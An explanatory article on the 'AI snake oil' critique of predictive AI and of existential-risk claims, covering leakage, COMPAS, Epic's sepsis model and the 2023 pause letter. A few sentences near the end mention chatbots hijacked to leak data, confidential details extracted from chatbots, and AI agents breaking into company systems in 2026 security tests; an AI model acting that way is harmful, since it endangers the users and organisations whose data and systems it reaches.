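# The "AI snake oil" critique of claims about existential risk from AI

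## What the critique claims, and the dispute it grew out of

The "AI snake oil" critique is a set of arguments against exaggerated claims about artificial intelligence. Its best-known proponents are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who study, among other things, software sold as able to predict what people will do. In 2023 they also challenged the idea that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In this debate the term nearly always means extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think the case for urgent action on this risk is badly flawed, and that talk of it draws attention and regulation away from documented harms, meaning those already observed from AI systems in use. Other researchers, journalists and campaigners make the same complaint, and people who worry about extinction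 reject it.

### Predictive and generative AI

The name goes back to Clark Stanley, who in 1893 cut open a live snake before a crowd in Chicago, boiled it and sold the onlookers a cure-all. Federal investigators later found that the product contained mineral oil, red pepper, turpentine and a fat that was probably beef. Hendrix (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, recounted these findings before interviewing Narayanan and Kapoor about their book of the same title. AI snake oil, by analogy, is an AI product that does not and probably cannot do what its seller claims. In an interview with Matsakis (2023), in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*, Narayanan reserved the label for AI that "doesn't work at all", which excludes useful products with inflated advertising.

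When the book came out in September 2024, Narayanan directed Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy and Kapoor was a doctoral candidate there. They already had a popular newsletter, and Time had put them on its 2023 list of influential people in AI, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Neither is hostile to AI. Narayanan calls himself a techno-optimist and uses AI to build phonics apps for his children. Kapoor told Hendrix that a peer reviewer had objected to the book's declared optimism.

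Most of what they call snake oil is predictive AI, software that forecasts a person's future, such as reoffending or job performance, to inform a decision about that person now. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined the same kind of software, which they called predictive optimization. Their example was COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant awaiting trial will commit another crime. Generative AI covers models that produce text, images, code or other content, and the agents developers build on them.

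Narayanan singles out prediction because the future is hard to foresee by any method, and because a poor forecast can still decide whether someone gets a job, insurance or bail. Some hiring tools score applicants on their facial expressions or on whether they keep their desks tidy. Narayanan told Matsakis that no studies of these tools existed, because the companies do not publish their data and researchers have no access. Without such studies, the claim that whole sectors sell snake oil is a strong suspicion rather than a finding, although researchers have documented failures of prediction tools in hospitals and welfare agencies. Employers with hundreds of applications per post buy the tools anyway. Narayanan told Hendrix that many of the tools are "elaborate random number generators" that give a personnel department an excuse for its shortlist. *AI Snake Oil*, a book excerpt in Stanford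 Social Innovation Review, points out that applicants can avoid employers who use such tools, but defendants cannot avoid a court's risk score.

In August 2026 Narayanan repeated the distinction in an interview with Fortune. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines* that the "snake oil" criticism largely does not extend to generative AI, which Narayanan considers useful to every knowledge worker and says gives its users "superpowers". The systems that people fear might escape human control are generative models and agents, and we can learn very little about them from evidence that a hiring tool is worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need separate arguments against existential risk, and they offer some.

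### The split before 2023

The complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction is older than ChatGPT. By 2020, researchers who studied the social effects of AI often divided themselves into a "near-term" camp and a "long-term" camp. The near-term camp worked on privacy, biased algorithms and crashes of self-driving cars. The long-term camp worked on the possible consequences of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human or superhuman ability across a broad range of tasks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, described open hostility between the camps. Some on the near-term side called the other camp's worries overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some on the long-term side thought their own problems were far more important than any others.

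Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the two labels conflate four differences:

- **Capabilities:** whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to work on problems that are well understood or on speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to work on harms of every size or to give priority to the largest.

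All four are matters of degree, and a researcher's position on one doesn't determine their position on the others. For example, someone who asks whether today's algorithms could entrench inequality irreversibly is studying the distant impacts of present capabilities. That question didn't fit well in either camp, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the field had neglected it as a result. The label "long-term" also doesn't suit the many people who expect an AI catastrophe, if one comes, within a few years or decades.

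The confusion also obscured what people disagreed about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case that superhuman AI could threaten humanity by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superhuman AI being close. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to achieve anything. The AI researcher Andrew Ng expressed the sceptical view in a much-repeated comparison, saying that worrying about advanced AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there.

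Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suspected that the disagreements were shallower than they looked, and thought the quarrel itself was the danger. They warned that if both groups fight over public attention as if it were fixed, policymakers may start to see them as rival interest groups and discount both. They cited nanotechnology, where a public feud in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley came to caricature the field. They proposed that the two camps borrow the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute unresolved.

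### Four claims that people run together

After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 the quarrel moved from academic papers into newspapers and legislatures, and critics began to make several claims in one breath:

1. Existential risk from AI is improbable, or nobody can know how probable it is.
2. Discussion of it diverts attention, money or law from documented harms. This is the distraction argument.
3. The discussion serves the interests of AI companies.
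4. People overstate what AI can do.

A 2023 opinion piece in Undark argues that the risk is speculative, that discussing it is a distraction, and that the discussion boosts the status of the people closest to AI. Narayanan made similar points in the interview with Matsakis, where he called the case for urgent action a "tower of fallacies", said that nobody had evidence for AI going rogue, and objected that the proposed remedies would concentrate power in a few companies. Kapoor added that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had spent over $200 million on existential risk from AI in about five years, and that this money shaped what researchers chose to study.

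The claims are logically separate. Suppose residents warn that a chemical plant could explode and destroy their town. If an explosion is very unlikely, but the council still checks for everyday leaks, the owner gains nothing from the scare and the plant makes everything it advertises, then only the claim of improbability is true. If the danger is real and the owner gains nothing, but the council moves its inspectors from checking leaks to planning for an explosion, then only the charge of diversion is true. The owner might instead profit from a strict new licence that rivals cannot afford, even though the danger is real, the council still checks for leaks and the plant makes what it advertises. And a plant that produces only half of what its brochure promises could still explode.

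Some participants hold one claim without another. When thousands of people signed a public letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI training, Narayanan mocked its questions about nonhuman minds. But Techdirt also quoted him as writing that these were "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, says that it takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to the outsized share of the debate that AGI receives. Its head of journalism makes a strong form of the claim about company interests. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI firms with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered bad news about their product by calling for more research. It argues that AI firms instead flood the debate with possible future dangers.

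Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Budgets, news coverage and statutes can show whether attention moved, and lobbying records can help show who gained, but none of these can establish how likely extinction is. Even solid proof that attention was diverted would not show that the diversion was a mistake, because if the risk is real, moving some attention towards it may have been right.

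Claims about capabilities are the easiest to test and the quickest to go out of date. Narayanan told Matsakis in September 2023 that scaling, the practice of making models larger and training them on more data, had "already basically stopped yielding dividends". Over the next three years, companies released far more capable models. That undercuts one of his reasons for thinking AGI was not close, but it does not affect the objection about concentrated power.

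### Two charges of bait-and-switch

In retail, a bait-and-switch means advertising one product to sell another. In this debate, it means raising concern about a familiar present harm, then using that concern to support measures against a speculative long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor used the phrase differently in *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* (2022), applying it to vendors who promise full automation and then, when a tool fails, point to fine print saying that a human should always make the final decision.

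One charge is that writers open with harms that readers recognise, such as bias or lost jobs, and end with machines taking over, so that the credibility of the opening carries over to the ending. The questions that Techdirt quoted from the pause letter run in this order, from automating jobs to losing control of civilisation. The order proves little by itself, since a writer may give separate evidence for each danger. Stix and Maas also identified a real scientific question, which is whether the failures of present systems are small-scale previews of what advanced systems might do. If they are, a writer can legitimately argue from one to the other.

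The other charge is that people campaign for laws against present harms in order to advance a long-term agenda. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes a related accusation against effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has supplied much of the money for work on AI risk. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement recruited people with global poverty and then steered them towards work on extinction risk. The bait in this case was malaria nets, which are unrelated to AI. The article quotes insiders at length, including the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI-risk charities agreed they should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". It also quotes a 2019 guide for members, which warned that newcomers might feel a "bait and switch" and advised mentioning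 the full range of causes early. These quotations show that influential members managed how the movement presented itself in public. They are weaker support for Weiss-Blatt's conclusion that the founders planned from the first day to mislead donors, since much of the discussion took place on open forums and several of the people quoted were objecting to the practice.

Ng makes the charge directly against anti-AI campaigns, though without using the phrase "snake oil". In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Ng expresses respect for anyone who sincerely fears extinction, but objects to organisations "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI".

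Some people who want action on existential risk from AI advise campaigning on everyday concerns first. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) counts extinction among the dangers that policy must address, but advises against leading with it. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children mobilised people most, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper argues that campaigns on the everyday concerns would create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks more broadly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly recommends starting with visible harm and building a fuller understanding of AI later. John Sherman, a campaigner whose main concern is existential risk, told Transformer in *The AI safety movement needs normies* that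 "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". These statements are public, so the strategy is not covert, but a parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children has probably not read them.

Motives can be hard to judge from outside, as they were when the British campaign group ControlAI sought a ban on deepfakes, AI-made fakes of real people's faces or voices. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 UK legislators backed the campaign, along with a coalition of organisations "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, later explained that the group had begun with short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, "to get things going funding-wise", and then raised money to focus on extinction. A ban would protect the same victims whatever its sponsors feared most. But a campaign like this would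 fit the open agreement that Stix and Maas recommended only if the allies knew each other's reasons.

This charge is also hard to reconcile with the distraction argument. When a group that fears extinction lobbies for laws on deepfakes or child safety, it adds to the effort against documented harms, so critics cannot accuse the same campaign of drawing effort away from those harms. They can still make the two accusations against different groups, or against one group in different years.

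Some of the sharpest objections to the strategy come from people who share the long-term worry. Alfour uses the term "Spectre" for the habit among AI-risk organisations of finding alternatives to telling the public honestly about extinction. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement built on everyone's everyday grievances will eventually drop existential risk from its demands. Andy Masley, who is very worried about advanced AI, keeps correcting false claims about data centres' environmental impact, even though readers often ask why he does not let them stand for the sake of AI safety.

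## 2019 to 2023: products that predict people's futures

Narayanan had already made much of the later case against predictive AI in a talk at MIT in November 2019, which he repeated for the public in January 2021 (Hulette, 2021, *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil*). The talk opened with a hiring tool sold as able to judge an applicant's personality from a 30-second video. In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan offered a hypothesis about why employers paid for it: "AI" is a loose name for many technologies, some of which had made real and well-publicised progress, and companies selling the rest exploited the public's confusion. AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, has nothing in common with a tool sold as able to predict job performance, but both are called AI.

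Narayanan sorted the uses of AI by how accurate they could become:

| Kind of task | Examples | Verdict in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Face recognition, speech to text, diagnosis from scans | Genuine, rapid progress | Each case has a correct answer to learn from |
| Automating judgment | Spam detection, essay grading, hate speech detection | Imperfect but improving | Reasonable people disagree about the correct answer |
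| Predicting social outcomes | Reoffending, job performance, children at risk | Fundamentally dubious | Nobody can see the future |

The table has no row for large language models. The talk's closest example to generative AI was deepfakes, which Narayanan placed under perception while admitting that they did not quite belong there. He mentioned AGI only in passing, saying that experts expected it in about 50 years and tend to be too optimistic.

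The talk's central claim was narrower than its title. Narayanan said that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than a score made by adding up points by hand for a few facts about a person. Narayanan called the claim falsifiable and promised to revise it if contrary evidence appeared. The claim is also compatible with prediction working to some degree. Penalty points on a driving licence, for example, crudely forecast accidents, and some studies have found them reasonably well calibrated. An AI product that only matches such a scheme is overpriced and hard to inspect, but it might still forecast better than the official it replaces.

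### The Fragile Families Challenge

Narayanan's main evidence was a contest based on the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around the year 2000. The study's staff interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, whom they also tested and measured at home. When the contest's organisers began planning, outside researchers could use the data up to age nine but not yet the data from age 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used that interval to set up a fair test. They gave entrants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of them, and asked entrants to predict the outcomes for the rest.

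The six outcomes were the child's school grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took part in job training. The organisers kept the final test data secret until the end, so nobody could tune a model to fit it. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries, and many used machine learning. Narayanan was one of the paper's many authors.

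The organisers scored each entry as follows:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model's predictions ÷ squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for every family scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is 89% as large as it would be if the forecaster guessed the average for every family, and at 0.05 it is 97% as large.

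The organisers also fitted a simple regression with four variables chosen by an expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or a close proxy for it, measured when the child was nine. The best entries beat this regression only slightly, and many entries did worse. Although the teams used different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. For eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for the families who experienced the event, and these are the families an agency would use such a model to find.

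The result fits Narayanan's claim well, but it comes from one setting. Salganik and colleagues warned that predictability probably varies with the outcome, the time gap, the data and the social group. Entrants had no genetic or geographic information. They also had only about 2,100 families with known outcomes to learn from, and six times as many variables as families, which is difficult for complex methods. A model trained on the records of millions of people might do better. The contest closed in August 2017, and its scores measure how that year's methods performed on that dataset.

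### Data leakage and the civil war papers

Many published papers seem to contradict Narayanan, since they report that complex models predict far better than older statistics. Kapoor and Narayanan found that a large number of such papers suffer from data leakage, an error in which researchers test a model on information it should not have had. Normally researchers split their records in two. They build the model on a training set and then measure its accuracy on a test set, which stands in for people the model has never met. Leakage breaks that separation. An invented example shows the effect:

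1. A researcher has 1,000 records of released prisoners, half of whom reoffended. The researcher trains a model on 800 records and keeps 200 for the test.
2. Through a copying error, 80 of the 200 test records also appear in the training set.
3. The model has found no real pattern, but it is complex enough to memorise every training record. It gets all 80 duplicates right. On the other 120 it does no better than a coin toss and gets about 60 right.
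4. The researcher reports 140 correct out of 200, or 70%.
5. On new prisoners, the model is right 50% of the time.

Suppose an old-fashioned formula with two inputs is right 60% of the time. It is too simple to memorise individual people, so it scores about 60% on this test with or without the duplicates. The researcher will report that the complex model is ten percentage points more accurate than the formula, when it is really ten points less accurate.

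Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe eight types of leakage, including duplicates, in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Sometimes an input reveals the answer, as in a study that predicted hypertension partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. In another study, researchers claimed that their model would work on new patients, but they had put samples from the same patients in both the training and test sets. Researchers can also train a model on data from after the events it has to predict, or leave the hardest cases out of the test, as one autism study did with borderline diagnoses.

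Kapoor and Narayanan closely examined civil war prediction, a field in which several papers had reported near-perfect results from complex models. Their search found 124 papers, and they kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. All four had appeared in leading journals. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, which let information pass between the two. Two others had wrongly reused a dataset filled in this way, and the last used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

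Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. In one of these nine, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's reported AUC was 0.85, but the plausible range ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

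Kapoor and Narayanan's count of papers affected by leakage has changed over time. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 329 papers in 17 fields in an early 2022 draft and 294 papers in the 2023 journal version. By its May 2024 update, Princeton University's running list under the same title had reached 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 publications that report such errors. Some revisions were downward; the draft counted all 62 papers in one radiology review as affected, and the later list counts 16.

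Kapoor and Narayanan call their totals a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers and never check the code. The totals don't measure what share of all such research is wrong, since Kapoor and Narayanan searched for publications that had found errors, and one review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648. Leakage means that the published test can't show a model is good, though the model may still be useful. Narayanan admits to several failures of this kind in earlier work.

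### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

A problem similar to leakage also affected a product that hospitals were using on patients. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems sold a model that updated each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. The company's software was already in use at 56% of US hospitals and health systems. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

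In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of a sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. A patient who set off an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

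Singh traced the gap to Epic's definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Singh said this definition had little clinical use, but did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

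These results are for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, and the company released a second in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the new version, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes and which each hospital trains on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same places. When the researchers counted only the scores from before a clinician had first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the new version's AUC still ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

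Most of the model's alerts are still false, mainly because few patients develop sepsis. At MetroHealth, the Cleveland system where the model scored highest, about 18 of every 1,000 patients did. The researchers set the alert threshold so that the model would catch 60% of them, or about 11. At that threshold it also wrongly flagged 4% of the other 982, or about 39. Roughly four flags in five were therefore wrong, even with an AUC of 0.92. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. The researchers did not design the study to test whether the model saves lives.

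Wang and colleagues report that Epic stopped selling the original one-size-fits-all model after the bad publicity. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025, while 731 hospitals were using the new version.

### Objections that more data would not remove

*Against Predictive Optimization* argues that software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their futures has flaws that better engineering cannot easily fix. Its central point is that an accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications that fitted their definition, and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, the hiring platform HireVue, the lender Upstart, and a tool that Allegheny County uses to decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. Their definition is narrower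 than the last row of Narayanan's 2019 table. For example, it excludes predictive policing because that software makes decisions about places rather than individuals.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many policy problems need only a good forecast. In their example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because carrying one has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real decision about people that works this way. Setting a higher bail, for instance, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A model trained on past cases predicts what will happen if officials keep deciding as before, but an official needs to know what would happen under each available choice.

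Two students might each have a 60% chance of dropping out, one because of debt and the other because of illness. A grant would cut the indebted student's risk to 20% but leave the ill student's risk unchanged. A perfectly accurate risk score would rank the two equally, so the college could not use it to decide which student to fund. More records of past dropouts would not help much unless some showed what happened when similar students received grants. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, likewise describes the limits of treating prediction as an isolated task and calls for more attention to interventions.

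Another objection is that developers often predict the wrong thing because the right thing is hard to measure. Optum's ImpactPro was meant to find patients with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted their medical costs. People with poor access to care can be very ill and still cost little. More data on costs would improve the model's predictions of costs, but not necessarily of needs. Narayanan pointed out in 2019 that COMPAS has a similar problem. Court data record arrests rather than crimes, so some of the score's accuracy may come from predicting whom the police will arrest.

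People also change their behaviour in response to the scores. One proposed system for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant. This would have given people with kidney disease a reason not to look after their kidneys, since kidney failure at a younger age would improve their chances of a transplant. People harmed by a score may have no way to contest it. In the Netherlands, an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and the government eventually resigned over it. Proper appeals would help, but they cost money, and saving money is a main reason for buying the software. Wang and colleagues add that a tool can satisfy a statistical test of fairness and still deepen an existing inequality.

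The other two of their seven objections concern accuracy, and there I think "more data will not cure it" is too strong. One is that the people a model is used on often differ from those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for decisions about detention before trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from about 300 US jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Local data could correct much of that. The other objection is that social outcomes are inherently hard to predict, and Wang and colleagues gave Epic's first sepsis model as an example. Its successor, which was trained locally and used a better definition of sepsis, did much better. This improvement makes the sepsis model a poor example of a fixed limit, but it doesn't refute what Narayanan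 said about social outcomes, because sepsis is a medical event only a few hours away.

Wang and colleagues rated the evidence for their eight case studies as concrete for some combinations of product and flaw and as partial or circumstantial for others, often because developers disclose so little. They propose reversing the burden of proof, so that developers must justify a product before anyone uses it. They illustrate the point with a fictional state that replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, teenagers who pass drive less carefully, and those who fail cannot find out why. Most readers would reject such a scheme, but Wang and colleagues suspect that we accept similar ones in courts and hospitals only because we are used to them.

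### Comparing the software with human decisions

The best reply to the critique is that someone still has to decide who gets bail, and people are bad at it too, so even a mediocre algorithm could be an improvement. The critics concede much of this. Wang and colleagues describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. Narayanan noted in 2019 that simple formulas often predict better than experts with years of training, because the same expert may judge the same facts differently on different occasions.

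Much of the evidence on both sides comes from COMPAS, a score based on 137 questions that officials put to defendants after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail. Scores run from 1 to 10, and 8 or above counts as high risk, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Officials had used COMPAS to assess more than a million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), which describes a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid.

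Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and they were right 62% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and a formula using only age and the number of previous offences was right 67% of the time. Police had rearrested 48% of these defendants, so anyone who predicted "no" every time would have been right 52% of the time.

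The near-tie between COMPAS and untrained strangers depended on how Dressel and Farid had run the test. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, pointed out that participants had seen only a few highly relevant facts and had learned after every answer whether they were right. A judge sees a thick file, much of it irrelevant, and may never learn how a case turned out. Lin and colleagues ran new experiments with 645 people and, under the original conditions, got almost the same result, with participants 64% accurate and COMPAS 65%.

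Under other conditions, the algorithms were more accurate than people. COMPAS was right 89% of the time about whether police would rearrest a defendant for a violent crime, which happened in 11% of cases. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. But COMPAS was no more accurate than simply predicting that nobody would be rearrested, which would also have been right 89% of the time. Participants were less accurate mainly because they overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was.

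Rankings are a better test. In another dataset, Lin and colleagues gave participants 15 facts about each offender and no feedback. The half of offenders whom participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who went on to reoffend, only slightly more than the 50% expected in a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R, an older checklist that courts and prisons use, contained 74%. A plain logistic regression that the researchers built reached 80%. In a second dataset the figures were closer together, at 57%, 62% and 66% respectively.

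These experiments tested members of the public rather than judges, so they support the reply only indirectly. They do show that the tie found in 2018 does not hold in general. They also complicate Narayanan's point about a few features, because the regression ranked people more accurately with 15 facts than with five. But they do not refute the central claim of 2019, since a simple statistical model matched or beat the established tools in every comparison. There is a fairly good case for replacing human guesswork with a formula, but a much weaker one for buying a formula that is secret and complicated.

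Some of the objections would still apply to a simple formula used to make decisions about individuals by forecasting their futures. It may predict arrests instead of crimes, and it cannot show a judge how high bail will affect a defendant. Judges face both problems too. Formulas have an advantage over many official rules, which often use crude, untested cut-offs, but Wang and colleagues answer that a well-designed points system can be about as accurate as machine learning and simple enough to work out by hand.

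*Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 paper on regulation, reports that judges and parole boards have relied increasingly on reoffending scores over the past decade. It also cites a 2016 finding by the news organisation ProPublica that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the COMPAS score wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. According to Murray's *How to spot real value in AI*, Narayanan still maintained in a later talk at MIT about *AI Snake Oil* that some tools used in hiring, lending and criminal justice simply do not work. For reoffending scores, that claim goes further than the evidence, which shows modest accuracy that a court could get from a short published formula. A defendant could check the arithmetic of such a formula and challenge a wrong entry.

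## 2023: the pause letter, the extinction statement and the charge of distraction

Much of the argument in 2023 was about two short public documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter in March. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about extinction. Critics accused both groups of distracting the public. But the groups asked for different things, and some strong objections to one document do not work against the other.

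### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. Other AI research could continue.

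The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability when AI causes harm, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic disruption. Much of this would have helped people whom AI was already harming. Liability rules, for example, might have immediately helped someone who had lost money by following a chatbot's bad advice.

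Elon Musk signed the letter, and his foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Some early signatures were fake, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute then began verifying names, and the number of signatures eventually reached 31,810.

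The signatories of the May statement held that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They named no law, agency or deadline. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of publication.

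DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the statement's preamble. According to the preamble, the statement was short because people found it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that governments and companies should confront the risk of extinction while also dealing with immediate problems such as misinformation. So neither group told anyone to ignore present harms. But the statement singled out extinction, whereas the letter had listed several kinds of harm, so the statement was easier to criticise as a distraction.

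### Three speculative harms and three present ones

Kapoor and Narayanan answered the letter when it had just over 1,000 signatures, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, effects on work, and safety are three of the main risks of AI. But they argued that in each case the signatories had chosen a speculative version of the risk and ignored one that was already hurting people.

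| Risk | Version they called speculative | Version they called real | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Malicious actors automate disinformation campaigns | People rely carelessly on tools that produce plausible text, true or not | CNET, a technology news site, found errors in 41 of 77 articles that an automated tool had drafted |
| Work | AI makes all jobs obsolete | Companies exploit labour and gain power over workers | Image generators used artists' work without payment; workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT earned under $2 an hour |
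| Safety | Humanity loses control of AI | Attackers exploit security flaws in existing models | Users had extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot on the market |

They argued that in a disinformation campaign, writing false text is easier than getting people to see it. Anyone could already download models able to write propaganda, yet no prominent campaign seemed to be using them. They worried more about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. As for safety, an attacker could hijack a chatbot-based assistant to leak someone's data or shut down a system, without any advance in the models' abilities. That danger became harder to distinguish from loss of control in 2026, when AI agents in security tests broke into real companies' systems.

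Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing risks, but they cited no budgets or counts of news coverage. They were more specific about how the letter might do harm. Fear of propaganda gives companies a reason to keep their models secret, which makes it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws. OpenAI had given that fear as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4. A pause would also do nothing for artists whose work companies had already used. They suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts, and thought that calls for a pause distracted from debates like that.

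The pairing is inexact because propaganda and unemployment are not in themselves existential risks, so only the comparison about safety sets extinction against a documented harm. The signatories' question about propaganda also didn't mention malicious actors. They asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth", which would include a faulty article about personal finance.

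CNET's articles were also a modest example of harm. The site's editor said that only a small number needed substantial correction, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. The rest had minor faults, such as an incomplete company name or vague wording. Kapoor and Narayanan's other example was a popular story about ChatGPT saving a dog's life with a correct diagnosis. They reasoned that for every such case there must be many wrong diagnoses that nobody hears about, which was plausible but, in March 2023, partly speculative.

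### Criti-hype and the nuclear comparison

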